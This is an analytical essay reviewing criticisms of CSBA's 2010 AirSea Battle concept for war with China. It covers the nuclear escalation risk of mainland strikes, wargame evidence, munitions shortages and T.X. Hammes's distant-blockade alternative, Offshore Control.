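# Criticisms of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' technology-centric strategy for future warfare

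## What did CSBA propose, and why is it called technology-centric?

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is an independent defence research institute in Washington. In 2010 it published AirSea Battle, a proposal for how the US Air Force and Navy could fight China in the western Pacific. In that report and later ones, its analysts argued that the United States should respond to China's missile build-up with long-range strike, stealth, sturdier communications and, increasingly, unmanned and automated weapons. Critics have objected that striking targets inside China could start a nuclear war, that a blockade from a distance would work better, and that AI and autonomy will not give the United States a lasting advantage. The first two objections depend on details of the 2010 proposal.

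### The problem CSBA saw

Van Tol, Gunzinger and colleagues made the proposal in *AirSea Battle* (2010). CSBA was independent but had close ties to the Pentagon, where all four authors had earlier careers. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, and Andrew Krepinevich, then CSBA's president, had both worked in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. Richard Halloran reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AirSea Battle* (2010) that CSBA, that office and the Air Force's Pacific command had staged half a dozen wargames together over three years and sent their findings to the chiefs of the Air Force and Navy.

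CSBA was worried about anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, which is the use of missiles, submarines, sensors and air defences to keep an enemy force out of a region or limit what it can do there. In CSBA's usage, anti-access weapons threaten fixed places such as large air bases, and area-denial weapons threaten moving targets, mainly ships. Krepinevich had been writing about the problem since the early 1990s. His companion paper *Why AirSea Battle?* (2010) argued that American forces in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf had typically worked from bases the enemy could not hit, with supplies crossing the ocean unhindered, but China was buying the means to end both advantages.

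Van Tol and colleagues drew on Chinese military writings to describe how a war might begin. In the first minutes, China would attack American satellites with lasers, missiles and jamming. Salvoes of ballistic and cruise missiles would hit air bases in Japan and on Guam, and other missiles would target warships up to 1,500 nautical miles from the Chinese coast. China would then switch to defense, leaving the United States to decide whether reversing a completed seizure was worth the losses.

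Several asymmetries made this look plausible. The United States had a few large, poorly protected bases on isolated islands, while China had 27 airfields within range of Taiwan alone. American commanders relied on satellites, but Chinese commanders could fall back on buried fibre-optic cable. A single Patriot interceptor cost about $2 million, usually far more than it cost China to add another missile to the attack. Still, this was a forecast that projected current trends forward ten to twenty years, and CSBA conceded that many of the Chinese systems were "still quite rudimentary" in 2010.

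### An operational concept and its assumptions

AirSea Battle is an operational concept for how forces would fight a campaign, not a strategy that defines what the war is for and how it ends. Van Tol and colleagues wrote that nobody should see it as a "war-winning" concept in itself, and they put any wider war strategy outside their scope. The concept's main purpose was deterrence, since Beijing would have less reason to try for a quick victory if it could not count on one.

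So it is a little unfair to fault the report for lacking a theory of victory. But some strategic judgements came in anyway, as assumptions. The authors listed seven "critical assumptions", of which five matter most for the later disputes:

- China strikes first. Even with warning, US forces would not have permission to pre-empt, so they must absorb the opening blow and keep fighting.
- Mutual nuclear deterrence holds. The authors pointed out that Germany in the Second World War and Iraq in 1991 both went down to defeat without using their chemical weapons.
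- Neither side's territory is a sanctuary. American forces would strike selected targets inside China from the outset.
- Japan and Australia fight as active allies. Without Japan, the authors thought, a successful defence of Taiwan or South Korea would be "problematic, at best".
- A long war favours the United States, because it could cut off China's seaborne trade while keeping most of its own. A footnote hedges this one: war-weariness and cyberattacks at home might eventually eat away the advantage.

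The authors recommended testing the concept with each assumption reversed, but they did not do so for the nuclear one. They wrote that if nuclear war broke out, discussion of conventional war would be irrelevant. That is true, but it leaves out the possibility that the conventional campaign might cause the nuclear war.

### How the campaign would run

The first of two stages has four lines of operation, which overlap in time.

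American and allied forces would first have to withstand the attack. Aircraft would disperse to rear airfields or move into hardened shelters. Carriers would stay out of range of Chinese missiles, and destroyers with missile defences would take up assigned stations. The authors expected to lose the use of Guam and of Kadena, the big American air base on Okinawa, at least temporarily, so air-defence reinforcements would go to eastern Japan.

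At the same time, the United States would try to blind China's battle network, the linked sensors, communications, command posts and weapons it uses to find and strike targets. Van Tol and colleagues called this contest the "scouting battle" and treated it as the centre of the campaign. American forces would disable Chinese satellites, preferably without leaving debris in orbit. They would attack the ground sites that support China's anti-satellite weapons and the over-the-horizon radars that detect distant ships. Navy fighters would shoot down surveillance drones far out at sea, and submarines would target seabed sensors.

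The third line is missile suppression, under the slogan "Kill the archer, not the arrow". The authors thought it highly unlikely that air attack would destroy more than a small fraction of China's mobile launchers, because there were too many of them and too much room to hide them. They hoped instead to keep the crews moving and hiding so that they could not easily fire together, and the defenders would face a "drizzle" of missiles rather than a "downpour". Cruise missiles launched from outside Chinese defences would hit fixed sites. Stealth aircraft would loiter over China to catch the mobile launchers, because a cruise missile takes too long to arrive. Some missile factories and storage sites were also on the target list.

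Finally, the allies would seize the initiative. Fighters would extend air cover from Japan over the East China Sea and down the Ryukyu Islands. Aircraft would drive Chinese warships from the nearby seas, perhaps within weeks. The allies would need months to deal with Chinese submarines, mostly by ambushing them as they left port or passed through the straits between the islands.

The second stage has four parts, some of which could begin during the first:

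- a protracted campaign to keep and exploit the initiative
- a "distant blockade" of Chinese trade
- the supply of forces across the Pacific
- a surge in weapons production, especially of guided munitions

### The missile example

One worked example shows how the pieces fit together, and why the authors would not give up strikes on the mainland. The numbers are invented. Suppose that ten Chinese missiles destroy an undefended forward base. Missile defences raise the price to twenty. Now suppose that American aircraft could be at any of five bases, and that China cannot see which one they are using. To be sure of stopping them, China has to fire at all five as though each had defences:

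5 bases × 20 missiles = 100 missiles

The United States needs to defend only the base in use. Hardened shelters and attacks on the launchers would raise the price further, though the authors give no figures for either.

In this example, missile defence doubles the number of missiles China needs to stop the aircraft, and concealment multiplies it by five. Concealment is also fairly cheap, since it requires only four spare airfields. But it works only while China doesn't know which island the aircraft are on. If a satellite or drone spots them, China again needs only twenty missiles, and the spare airfields no longer help.

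Blinding China matters even for the defense of bases, which do not move. China would know where Guam is, but not whether engineers had repaired the runway or whether any bombers were parked there. Ships benefit more directly, since a missile aimed at a carrier needs a recent position. The method suits Guam and the islands around it better than Okinawa, because China had far more short-range missiles than long-range ones, and CSBA accepted that the United States was less likely to exhaust the short-range stock.

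Much of China's surveillance equipment is on the mainland. Jamming, decoys and cyberattacks could disrupt some of this surveillance without bombing the mainland, but CSBA proposed early strikes by penetrating aircraft on the long-range radars and the ground sites for anti-satellite weapons. Without those strikes, the figure in the example falls from 100 back towards 20. The size of the fall depends on how well the other methods work, which the report does not estimate. The concept is therefore hard to separate from mainland strikes, its most dangerous part, which is why the nuclear dispute has centred on them.

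The authors tried to restrict the strikes to a "limited number of very high-leverage targets" and expected the highest political leaders to decide on them. Larger attacks might depend on what China did first, such as terror bombing Japanese cities. Yet the target list covers air defences, command posts, surveillance systems, anti-satellite forces, missile launchers and missile factories, and Beijing seems unlikely to see strikes on all of these as limited.

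### What the label captures

Van Tol and colleagues closed with 21 groups of recommendations to the Air Force and Navy. The main purchases were:

- long-range stealth strike aircraft, with or without a pilot, able to find targets on their own when communications fail
- stealthy surveillance aircraft that could stay over defended territory for long periods
- undersea robots, including mines that travel to their assigned positions
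- directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, for missile defence, once they became cost-effective
- better cyber and electronic warfare, including large numbers of decoys

CSBA also wanted to shift spending toward long-range strike. It estimated that the Pentagon planned to invest roughly twenty times as much in short-range strike as in long-range strike.

"Technology-centric" is a reasonable description of much of the proposal. The report defines the danger by what Chinese weapons can do, reasoning that intentions can change overnight, and mostly proposes more capable American weapons in response. It says much less about what China might want or what would persuade it to stop. The report also acknowledges that success would depend heavily on whether the Pentagon changed its buying plans over the coming decade, so the campaign relied in part on equipment that did not yet exist.

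The "technology-centric" label doesn't fit many of the report's recommendations, though: harden some of the facilities on Guam, repair runways faster, refurbish old airfields on Tinian, Saipan and Palau, buy more tankers and stockpile more munitions. According to Halloran, Air Force crews were grading the fuel storage and parking ramps of Indonesian airfields for possible wartime use. CSBA was also wary of some high technology. It criticised the Pentagon for building "elaborate" but fragile networks and proposed "week without space" exercises, in which forces would practise fighting without satellites. The report barely mentions AI, and it includes autonomous machines mainly because CSBA expected communications to fail. CSBA made larger claims for automation in later reports.

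### The Pentagon's own Air-Sea Battle

The Pentagon had a separate concept with almost the same name. An April 2014 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, advised readers to use the hyphen to tell CSBA's AirSea Battle from the Pentagon's Air-Sea Battle. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had ordered the official effort in July 2009. When CSBA (2010) released its report on 18 May 2010, Gunzinger called it a "useful counterpoint" to the services' own work. The Pentagon did not officially release its concept until November 2011, so for a year and a half the detailed version that outsiders could read was CSBA's, which named China and described strikes on its territory.

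The official version reads quite differently. In an unclassified summary, the Air-Sea Battle Office (2013) described a way to develop forces that could "disrupt, destroy and defeat" A2/AD threats, and stated that it was neither a strategy nor a plan for any specific region or adversary. The summary does not mention China. Still, the two concepts strongly resemble each other. Both assume an attack with little warning and target the enemy's sensors and command links. The Naval Institute article also traced both to Net Assessment wargames and noted that the early official documents, like CSBA's, assumed that nuclear deterrence would hold. The full concept stayed classified, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much further the similarity went.

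The Pentagon dropped the name Air-Sea Battle on 8 January 2015, when Lieutenant General David Goldfein, the director of the Joint Staff, signed a memo replacing it with the Joint Concept for Access and Maneuver in the Global Commons. The service chiefs had approved work on a revision the previous September. The memo also moved the Air-Sea Battle Office's work into the Joint Staff, according to *Pentagon Bids Adieu to Air-Sea Battle Name* (2015). The office said in The National Interest's *Securing Operational Access* (2015) that the task needed forces from all five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), not only two. Inside Defense reported that the change followed complaints that the old concept was too narrow and had failed to make the services' forces work together. The change probably had a diplomatic motive too. The Naval Institute article had urged a new name because "battle"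 was antagonising Asian governments. A sceptic in The National Interest's *Redefining AirSea Battle* thought that the Pentagon had kept the same concept under a title dull enough to escape debate.

The finished text, which the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved on 19 October 2016, suggests that more than the title had changed. Hutchens, Dries and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Concept for Access and Maneuver in the Global Commons*, explained that the old concept had tried to defeat A2/AD weapons systematically so that American forces could operate as they preferred, while the new one aimed to defeat the enemy's plan with those weapons still working. They wrote that the concept changed because A2/AD capabilities had evolved faster than expected and "could only be dismantled at high levels of risk". They were writing about the Pentagon's concept, but CSBA's blinding and suppression campaigns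 face the same difficulty.

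## Would striking mainland China be worth the nuclear risk?

Critics of mainland strikes worry most about inadvertent escalation, in which one side misreads the other's conventional attacks and the war turns nuclear without either side having planned it. T.X. Hammes of the National Defense University raised this problem in *Offshore Control* (2012), which proposed a blockade instead and called Air-Sea Battle "inherently escalatory". He was writing about the Pentagon's concept, which he took to require early and repeated attacks on the Chinese mainland. The criticism applies at least as well to CSBA's version, since CSBA wanted strikes inside China from the outset.

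### How conventional strikes could lead to nuclear use

Hammes wrote that because the United States does not understand how China would decide to use nuclear weapons, it should avoid attacks that Beijing might misread. Strikes on conventional A2/AD weapons, for example, could look like an effort to blind China and cut its leaders off from their nuclear forces.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge worked out the mechanism in more detail. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argued that a conventional war could give Chinese leaders reasonable grounds to fear "conventional counterforce", the use of ordinary weapons to destroy or endanger a nuclear arsenal. The United States need not intend this. In testimony to a congressional commission, Talmadge (2021), in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, described how closely China's conventional and nuclear forces overlap:

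- The DF-21 missile has conventional and nuclear versions. Separate brigades operate them, but the brigades are attached to the same bases, and their launch sites look alike.
- Crews can reportedly swap the warheads on the longer-range DF-26 quickly. Any attack on its launchers is therefore an attack on nuclear-capable launchers.
- China uses the same shore transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its nuclear missile submarines. Destroying them would help the US Navy in a conventional fight, but would also cut Beijing off from its nuclear boats.
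- Gaps in China's air defences would let American aircraft reach conventional missiles, and perhaps nuclear forces too.

None of these losses would disarm China, which keeps intercontinental missiles far inland. But Talmadge worried that Chinese leaders, poorly informed because American forces had just attacked their sensors and communications, might conclude from the pattern of losses that the United States was going after their entire nuclear arsenal. A limited nuclear strike, on a threatening air base or over empty ocean, could then seem like the least bad way to stop the attacks. CSBA's blinding campaign would add to this danger because it aims to leave Chinese commanders unsure of what is happening.

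Talmadge's main historical evidence is the border crisis of 1969. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards that March, and Chinese leaders at first dismissed Moscow's veiled nuclear threats. Then they learned that Soviet officials had discussed attack plans with other governments. On three occasions they believed a nuclear strike was imminent, and once they suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. They put their own rudimentary nuclear force on alert. Archives later showed that Moscow had never meant to carry out the threat. This is one case from Mao's China, and it ended in negotiations. But Chinese leaders changed their minds about the threat within months, even though nobody was bombing their missile bases.

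Hammes also argued that whoever strikes first gains a lot, because American forces depend on satellites and computer networks, and attackers have the advantage in both space and cyberspace. Leaders would therefore have to decide within seconds or minutes, on preliminary reports. CSBA partly met this objection by recommending backup communications and training without satellites. But van Tol and colleagues thought China might depend more on its own satellites in the first hours of a war, when it would need them to find targets, which gives the United States a reason to attack them early. CSBA assumed that Washington would not strike first, but Beijing has no particular reason to rely on that assumption.

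In 2021, Talmadge herself described the risk of Chinese nuclear use as "still very low in absolute terms", though growing. Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, examined how well China's nuclear forces and their command system would survive, and judged the risk of inadvertent escalation "extremely low", provided both sides restrained themselves in their planning and operations. Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, had put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero". In a reply to Talmadge, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Blair complained that her argument had the United States launching a full-scale air and missile assault immediately. Whether or not that is a fair account of her argument, such an assault is fairly close to what CSBA proposed. A reader could accept both Wu's and Blair's estimates and still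 think that AirSea Battle falls outside the conditions on which they depend.

### Does CSBA's assumption hold?

CSBA assumed that nuclear deterrence would hold, on the analogy of the chemical weapons that Germany and Iraq never used.

The analogy shows that governments sometimes hold back terrible weapons even when they are losing, probably in part because they fear a worse reply. But it concerns deliberate use, and the critics mainly worry about misreading. Neither Germany nor Iraq relied on chemical weapons as its last protection against a nuclear-armed enemy, so neither had to choose between using such a deterrent and losing it. Iraq is also a weak case because the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad and the regime survived.

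Van Tol and colleagues were aware of at least part of the problem. In a footnote to their discussion of whether blinding China's surveillance would favour the United States, they acknowledge that attacks on either side's early-warning satellites "would have an immediate effect on strategic nuclear and escalation issues". They then set the matter aside as beyond the scope of the paper, which is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable but does not show that the campaign would be safe.

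### Colby's defence and Hammes's reply

Elbridge Colby, who was not a CSBA author, gave a fuller defence in *Don't Sweat AirSea Battle* (The National Interest, 2013). He became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025. Colby thought both governments would have overwhelming reasons to keep a war non-nuclear. The United States could limit its strikes to an area near the fighting and avoid targets such as leadership compounds. China had far fewer nuclear weapons and would lose a nuclear war, along with everything its leaders wanted to protect. He also thought that ruling out mainland strikes would leave American allies exposed to Chinese missiles, with no way to hit their source.

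Colby also pointed to China's spending on air defences, asking why Beijing would build them if it planned to answer conventional strikes with nuclear weapons. This is decent evidence that China expects to fight off such strikes by conventional means, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if the defences failed. Air defences also protect nuclear forces as well as conventional ones.

Colby wrote that an AirSea Battle approach, unless planners deliberately restrained it, could raise the chance of nuclear war by hitting systems that China's nuclear forces depend on to survive. He and the critics agreed on how such strikes could lead to nuclear war, but disagreed about whether American planners could control that risk.

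In *Sorry, AirSea Battle Is No Strategy*, published in The National Interest, Hammes argued that the strikes were not worth the risk. He replied that carefully limiting them would require intelligence that the United States had lacked in its recent wars. American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, so he saw little reason for Beijing to trust that the next bombs were aimed only at tactical targets. He also thought the strikes would achieve too little, since success would mostly give American forces the ability to make more strikes. And he doubted that Americans would trade a dozen cities to test their nuclear superiority.

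Colby's confidence depended on the two arsenals not changing much, but China's has since grown. The Pentagon has estimated that China had about 500 warheads in 2023 and projected 1,000 by 2030. This build-up weakens one of Colby's arguments, because American superiority does less to restrain Beijing when China has a larger force. It also weakens one of Talmadge's, because a larger force is harder to disarm, so Chinese leaders should have less reason to panic when conventional strikes destroy a few launchers.

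Chinese and American experts also seem to be confident about different things. In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) found that Chinese strategists expected a war with the United States to stay non-nuclear, which could make them slow to notice escalation risks. American experts worried more that a war would go nuclear, but were more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. If both views guided policy, each side might take the risk that the other considered most dangerous.

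### What the wargames found

The most extensive test of these arguments comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington institute separate from CSBA. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024) reports on a wargame of a 2028 invasion of Taiwan, run 15 times with 85 participants. The rules for US strikes on the mainland ranged from a complete ban, to clearly non-nuclear targets only, such as ports loading invasion ships, to any target, including dual-use missiles and nuclear command posts. China had low-yield nuclear weapons in some games but not in others.

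The results mostly favoured Colby. Strikes on clearly non-nuclear targets never led a China team to consider nuclear use seriously. Neither did accidental damage to nuclear forces, which occurred when US teams sank missile submarines, destroyed nuclear warheads during attacks on conventional rockets, and hit dual-purpose command posts. In one game the US team deliberately used conventional weapons to attack every Chinese nuclear platform it could reach, and struck leadership targets as well. The China team took this calmly because it could still destroy many American cities.

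The main pressure to use nuclear weapons came from the prospect of defeat. In 12 CSIS games the China team's invasion was failing, and in seven of those it recommended nuclear weapons to rescue the campaign. Three games ended with an exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people. One US team also used nuclear weapons first, after heavy early losses wrongly convinced it that it was losing. *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, criticises a 2016 RAND study's claim that nuclear use was unlikely because neither side would see its prospects as dire enough. The games support that criticism, but not the article's worry about the mainland strikes themselves.

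These findings suggest that the nuclear danger comes from the strikes' success rather than from the strikes themselves. If AirSea Battle helped defeat an invasion, it could cause the crisis in which Chinese leaders would be most tempted to risk using nuclear weapons, but so could any other plan that defeated one. Cancian and colleagues therefore recommended preparing face-saving ways for China to withdraw, and advised against ruling out mainland strikes.

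Cancian and colleagues stressed that their 15 games could not estimate the probability of nuclear war. The players acted as military commanders, and the organisers told them to judge nuclear weapons mainly by military usefulness. The organisers approved every request to use nuclear weapons, but did not tell the players beforehand that they would. Only about a quarter of those playing China were experts on the country. The researchers also cautioned that nuclear losses in the deliberate campaign were modest, and that larger losses might have produced a different response.

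The games are also a limited test of Talmadge's argument, because the organisers displayed China's missiles and warheads as coloured pieces on a board. A China team could see what it had left and did not have to wonder whether a silent submarine had been sunk or was merely out of contact. Talmadge's mechanism depends on that kind of doubt. The games are therefore good evidence that well-informed Chinese commanders would tolerate mainland strikes, but much weaker evidence about how leaders would react if a blinding campaign had cut off their information.

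In one of two exercises run by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, the China team responded to attacks on the mainland by firing a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam (CNAS 2023). According to Cancian and colleagues, that exercise was set in 2030 and gave China a more developed arsenal, while the China team in a 2027 scenario used no nuclear weapons. One team's choice is weak evidence, but it does mean that war plans should not assume China would never use nuclear weapons just because the CSIS games produced no nuclear use.

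A newer exercise led to nuclear use by a different route. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a game that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held in October 2025 with 15 participants. The scenario began three weeks into a war in 2030, after American strikes had hit missile systems that could carry nuclear warheads and China had dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Even so, the China team never seriously considered using them first, because it was winning. The US team, nearly out of guided weapons and jet fuel, went first by sending bombers with a mix of nuclear and conventional weapons against Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland.

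In the CSIS games, by contrast, no team used nuclear weapons to make up for running out of munitions. The difference may arise because the Heritage scenario began with some American munitions stocks already below 40 per cent of what the forces needed. Keay and Peters concluded that American hesitation had been damaging and that the United States needed more kinds of theatre nuclear weapons. One game seems too little evidence for that, especially as the China players said they would have kept fighting and retaliated.

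### Would a president approve the strikes?

Hammes doubted that a president would authorise the early strikes on mainland China that CSBA assumed. He pointed out that Truman and Johnson both refused to strike China, even when hundreds of thousands of American troops were fighting in Korea and Vietnam.

The precedent is useful but imperfect, because in CSBA's scenario China opens the war with missile attacks on American bases, including those on Guam, which is American territory. Neither Truman nor Johnson faced such an attack, and a president who had just lost an air base might feel much more pressure than they did to strike back at the launchers.

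Still, approval for mainland strikes is far from certain. Cancian and colleagues varied it between games because they thought commanders would not control it. In the third turn of the Heritage exercise, the US team discussed how to respect Chinese red lines and concluded, "Don't attack mainland". One turn later, it attacked the mainland with nuclear weapons. The exercise suggests that early restraint may not last, and that American forces need a way to fight if permission comes late or never.

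Sparing the mainland might also encourage China to show restraint. In CSIS's wargames, China teams sometimes refrained from attacking Guam or Japan when the rules barred US strikes on the mainland. When US teams did strike the mainland, China teams often cited this as a justification for conventional attacks on Japan. CSBA's scenario leaves little room for such mutual restraint, because China has already hit the bases.

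### Would the strikes work?

Even a modest nuclear risk is hard to justify if the strikes achieve little. CSBA itself hoped to disrupt most of China's mobile launchers, not to destroy them. Hammes was more scornful, writing that "killing the archer" really meant playing "whack-a-mole in highly contested airspace". He pointed out that American aircraft had struggled to find mobile missiles in Iraq, where the terrain was simple and they faced no serious opposition in the air. He added that China could keep its launchers in tunnels and garages, or disguise them as soft-drink lorries and drive them around a city.

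Talmadge warned against taking too much comfort from Iraq, because China's intercontinental missiles are larger and less mobile than Iraq's Scuds, and American intelligence has probably tracked them more closely in peacetime. This creates a trade-off for CSBA. The better American forces become at hunting mobile launchers, the more the strikes would protect American bases, but the more reason China would have to fear for its nuclear missiles.

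In *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific* (2016), Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich questioned whether the United States needed the deep strikes. They argued that launchers can hide on land and that the same technology helps defenders on both sides. China could make nearby seas and airspace very dangerous, but they expected its denial zone to reach only roughly 400 to 600 kilometres. Van Tol and colleagues had described threats to warships up to 1,500 nautical miles (about 2,800 kilometres) from China. If Biddle and Oelrich are right, much of the ocean that CSBA wanted to reopen by force would stay open anyway.

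Biddle and Oelrich's argument weakens the case for strikes meant to keep the wider Pacific open to ships and aircraft. It does not settle the question for Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometres from the mainland and well inside either estimate. It also offers little help to air bases, since they cannot move. The case for suppressing missiles that threaten fixed bases is stronger, though hardened shelters and dispersal can provide some of the same protection without striking the mainland.

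### Enough missiles for the campaign?

Van Tol and colleagues at CSBA also warned in 2010 that a high-intensity war would quickly exhaust American stocks of guided weapons, and that without much larger inventories the fighting might have to pause for months. The Navy had only enough Tomahawk cruise missiles to fill its launch tubes about one and a half times. Warships and submarines could not reload these missiles at sea, and factories lacked the spare capacity and skilled workers to increase production fast.

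The 2026 war with Iran has made that warning look sound. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, drawing partly on CSIS estimates, calculated how much American forces used in the 39-day campaign. Its figures appear in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026):

| Weapon | Reported use | Share of pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% |
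| THAAD interceptors, for high-altitude missile defence | 190–290 | about 53–81% |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | at least 1,000 | about one-third |
| Precision Strike Missiles, fired from the ground | no total given | about 45% |

The institute expected the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to recover. By August, the Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The Trump administration has at times denied that there is a shortage. In *Munition Inventories*, a CSIS update from November, Park (2026) judged some stocks to be in good shape and a few "critically short".

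The shortages affect both halves of CSBA's plan. American commanders short of interceptors would have more reason to attack launchers before they fire, but fewer Tomahawks to do it with. In the CSIS games, US forces ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first few days, even though the games began with stocks not yet reduced by the Iran war.

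## Would a distant blockade work better?

T.X. Hammes proposed a strategy called Offshore Control, which would stop China's seaborne trade at distant straits, beyond the reach of most Chinese weapons, without attacking the mainland. *China, the German Analogy, and the New AirSea Operational Concept* (2011), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, had already defended distant blockade as a workable and cheaper answer to A2/AD weapons. Hammes later explained that the Pentagon's policy staff asked him to write a strategy after studying the early writings on AirSea Battle in 2010, because they thought the technology was unaffordable and could not see what strategy it served.

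### How Offshore Control would work

Hammes published two versions in 2012. The shorter one rests on three assumptions:

- China starts the war. This is the hardest case for the United States, because China picks the moment.
- The war is long. Wars between major powers have usually lasted years, though Hammes admitted that nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would shorten or lengthen one.
- Washington does not understand how Beijing would decide to use nuclear weapons.

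Because of that nuclear uncertainty, Hammes ruled out sending American forces into Chinese airspace, trying to bring down the Communist Party, or trying to force its surrender. In the shorter paper, he aimed for a ceasefire and a return to pre-war boundaries. In the longer paper, he settled for "a modified version of the status quo" but did not say which modifications the United States could accept.

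The plan is built around the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines. Hammes labelled its three parts "deny", "defend" and "dominate":

- Deny: inside the chain, submarines, mines and a few aircraft would sink ships that entered a declared exclusion zone.
- Defend: along the chain, American forces would help willing allies protect their own land, sea and airspace. Chinese forces would have to attack at long range into prepared defences.
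- Dominate: beyond the chain, American forces would intercept large merchant ships at the Malacca, Lombok and Sunda straits and on the routes around Australia. They would also cover the Panama Canal and the Strait of Magellan in case ships took the long way round.

Hammes's strategy required bases only in Australia, and it did not require any ally to let American forces attack China from its soil. That is easier for allies to accept than a plan that depends on Japan joining the war at once. But an article in War on the Rocks assumed that a blockade would have the explicit support of the countries that control the straits, including Indonesia and Malaysia. Indonesia might be reluctant to give that support, since China was already its largest trading partner when Hammes wrote.

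Offshore Control also risks escalation. American submarines would sink ships in China's near seas, where they could hit a nuclear missile submarine by mistake. Hammes accepted that a blockade is escalatory, but argued that it takes effect over weeks and leaves China's early-warning and command systems alone, so leaders on both sides have time to think.

### Could the United States stop the ships?

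Hammes wanted to control the supertankers and the container ships too big for the old Panama Canal, instead of searching every merchant ship. He chose them because China's trade depends on them and they are easy to track. He counted about 900 worldwide in his shorter paper, and in the longer one he expected almost 1,500 very large ships by 2015.

The Navy has too few warships to do this alone, so soldiers or Marines would travel aboard the merchant ships to make sure they did not trade with China. Hammes did not say how large the boarding parties would be. Suppose that each has twelve people:

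900 ships × 12 people = 10,800 people

1,500 ships × 12 people = 18,000 people

Adding a relief team for every ship would double those figures to roughly 22,000 and 36,000. The Army and Marine Corps could probably find that many, and those totals are high because they assume a team on every such ship in the world, not just those near Asia. Moving the teams around would be harder. Hammes suggested using amphibious ships, rented commercial vessels and contract helicopters.

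Leakage is a bigger problem than manpower. China could move cargo in smaller ships, which would give the blockaders many more to check. Replacing one ship that carries 18,000 standard containers takes nearly four that carry 5,000 each. Hammes answered that small ships cost more per container. His slides from December 2015 gave the goal as making China's exports uncompetitive, so the blockade would act more like a heavy tax than a complete barrier. His count of 900 also leaves out the bulk carriers that bring China iron ore, coal and grain, although the exclusion zone would threaten those too.

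Since 2012, China has built up its oil reserves, added pipelines from Russia and put millions of electric cars on the road. These changes would weaken an oil embargo, but Hammes never relied on one. He noted that about 80 per cent of China's imported oil passed through the Strait of Malacca, but argued that a collapse in trade would cut China's need for oil anyway. In his 2015 slides, he wrote that an energy blockade "will NOT be decisive".

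Overland routes are a poor replacement for container ships. A train carrying 100 standard containers would need 180 trips to match one of the largest ships that Hammes described. So he was probably right that China could not rebuild its export trade by rail. Supplying an army takes much less freight, though, and friendly neighbours could help with that for a long time.

The growth of China's navy is a bigger problem for Hammes's argument. He wrote in 2013 that China could defeat a distant blockade by force only if it built a navy able to protect its own trade, which would take decades and trillions of dollars. He added that China might already have started. China had no aircraft carrier in service when his longer paper appeared in June 2012, and it now has three. Chinese warships near Malacca would still fight far from their land-based aircraft and missiles, so the blockade probably remains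 feasible, but Hammes's argument weakens as China builds more ships.

### CSBA wanted a blockade too

Like Hammes, CSBA proposed a distant blockade, though it also proposed bombing. The blockade is part of the second stage of AirSea Battle. Van Tol and colleagues thought it could be the allies' most effective operation in a long war, and expected it to be preferable to large-scale operations inside China. They also agreed with Hammes that other analysts exaggerated China's dependence on seaborne oil, and that halting all shipping in and out of Chinese ports would hurt China much more than cutting off its oil.

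The methods are also similar. CSBA would intercept ships as they entered the southern end of the South China Sea and seize cargoes where possible instead of sinking them. Van Tol and colleagues noted that the small warships best suited to this work lack weapons heavy enough to stop a large ship that refuses to halt, so they wanted Air Force bombers on call. They thought the blockade might also require cutting China's undersea telecommunications cables and seizing or destroying its offshore energy installations.

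Most of the ships and aircraft enforcing a distant blockade would be too vulnerable to send near China, so the United States could run a blockade and a strike campaign at the same time. Hammes thought that an attack on the mainland would most likely lead to a long war that included a blockade anyway.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether strikes should come first and whether the mainland should stay off limits throughout. Hammes thought the early strikes would add a nuclear risk to a campaign that would lead to a blockade anyway. CSBA thought that without them China could keep firing at allied bases with little interference. The missile shortages after the Iran war lend some support to CSBA's concern, because Offshore Control rules out attacks on the launchers and so depends even more on interceptors.

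The two sides also disagree about what to buy in peacetime. Hammes said Offshore Control needed only existing forces and modest additions, and suggested buying six more attack submarines for about the price of one aircraft carrier. CSBA wanted a new generation of long-range stealth aircraft.

### How would the war end?

Hammes's main complaint about Air-Sea Battle was that it had no theory of victory. His own theory is that China would tire of the economic damage, announce that it had "taught the enemy a lesson" and stop fighting. He thought China had ended its conflicts in Korea and with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam this way. Bombing the mainland would make that claim harder to believe and would anger the public, which could prevent Chinese leaders from ending the war.

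Korea is the best of these precedents. China fought there for almost three years, American forces never bombed its territory, and the armistice line ran close to the original border. The wars with India and Vietnam fit less well, since China called off each offensive after about a month and faced no blockade. None of the four precedents required Beijing to give up something it valued as much as Taiwan.

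Elbridge Colby took the opposite view from Hammes. In The National Interest's *The War over War with China*, he argued that a government settles a limited war when it sees some benefit in settling or some harm in continuing. Strikes, he wrote, would steadily reduce China's ability to fight while leaving its core interests intact, giving it a reason to stop and a dignified way out. Under a blockade, he thought, China would fight with "near impunity" and could replace much of its lost trade across its land borders. He also doubted that comfortable Americans would outlast the Chinese public in a test of endurance.

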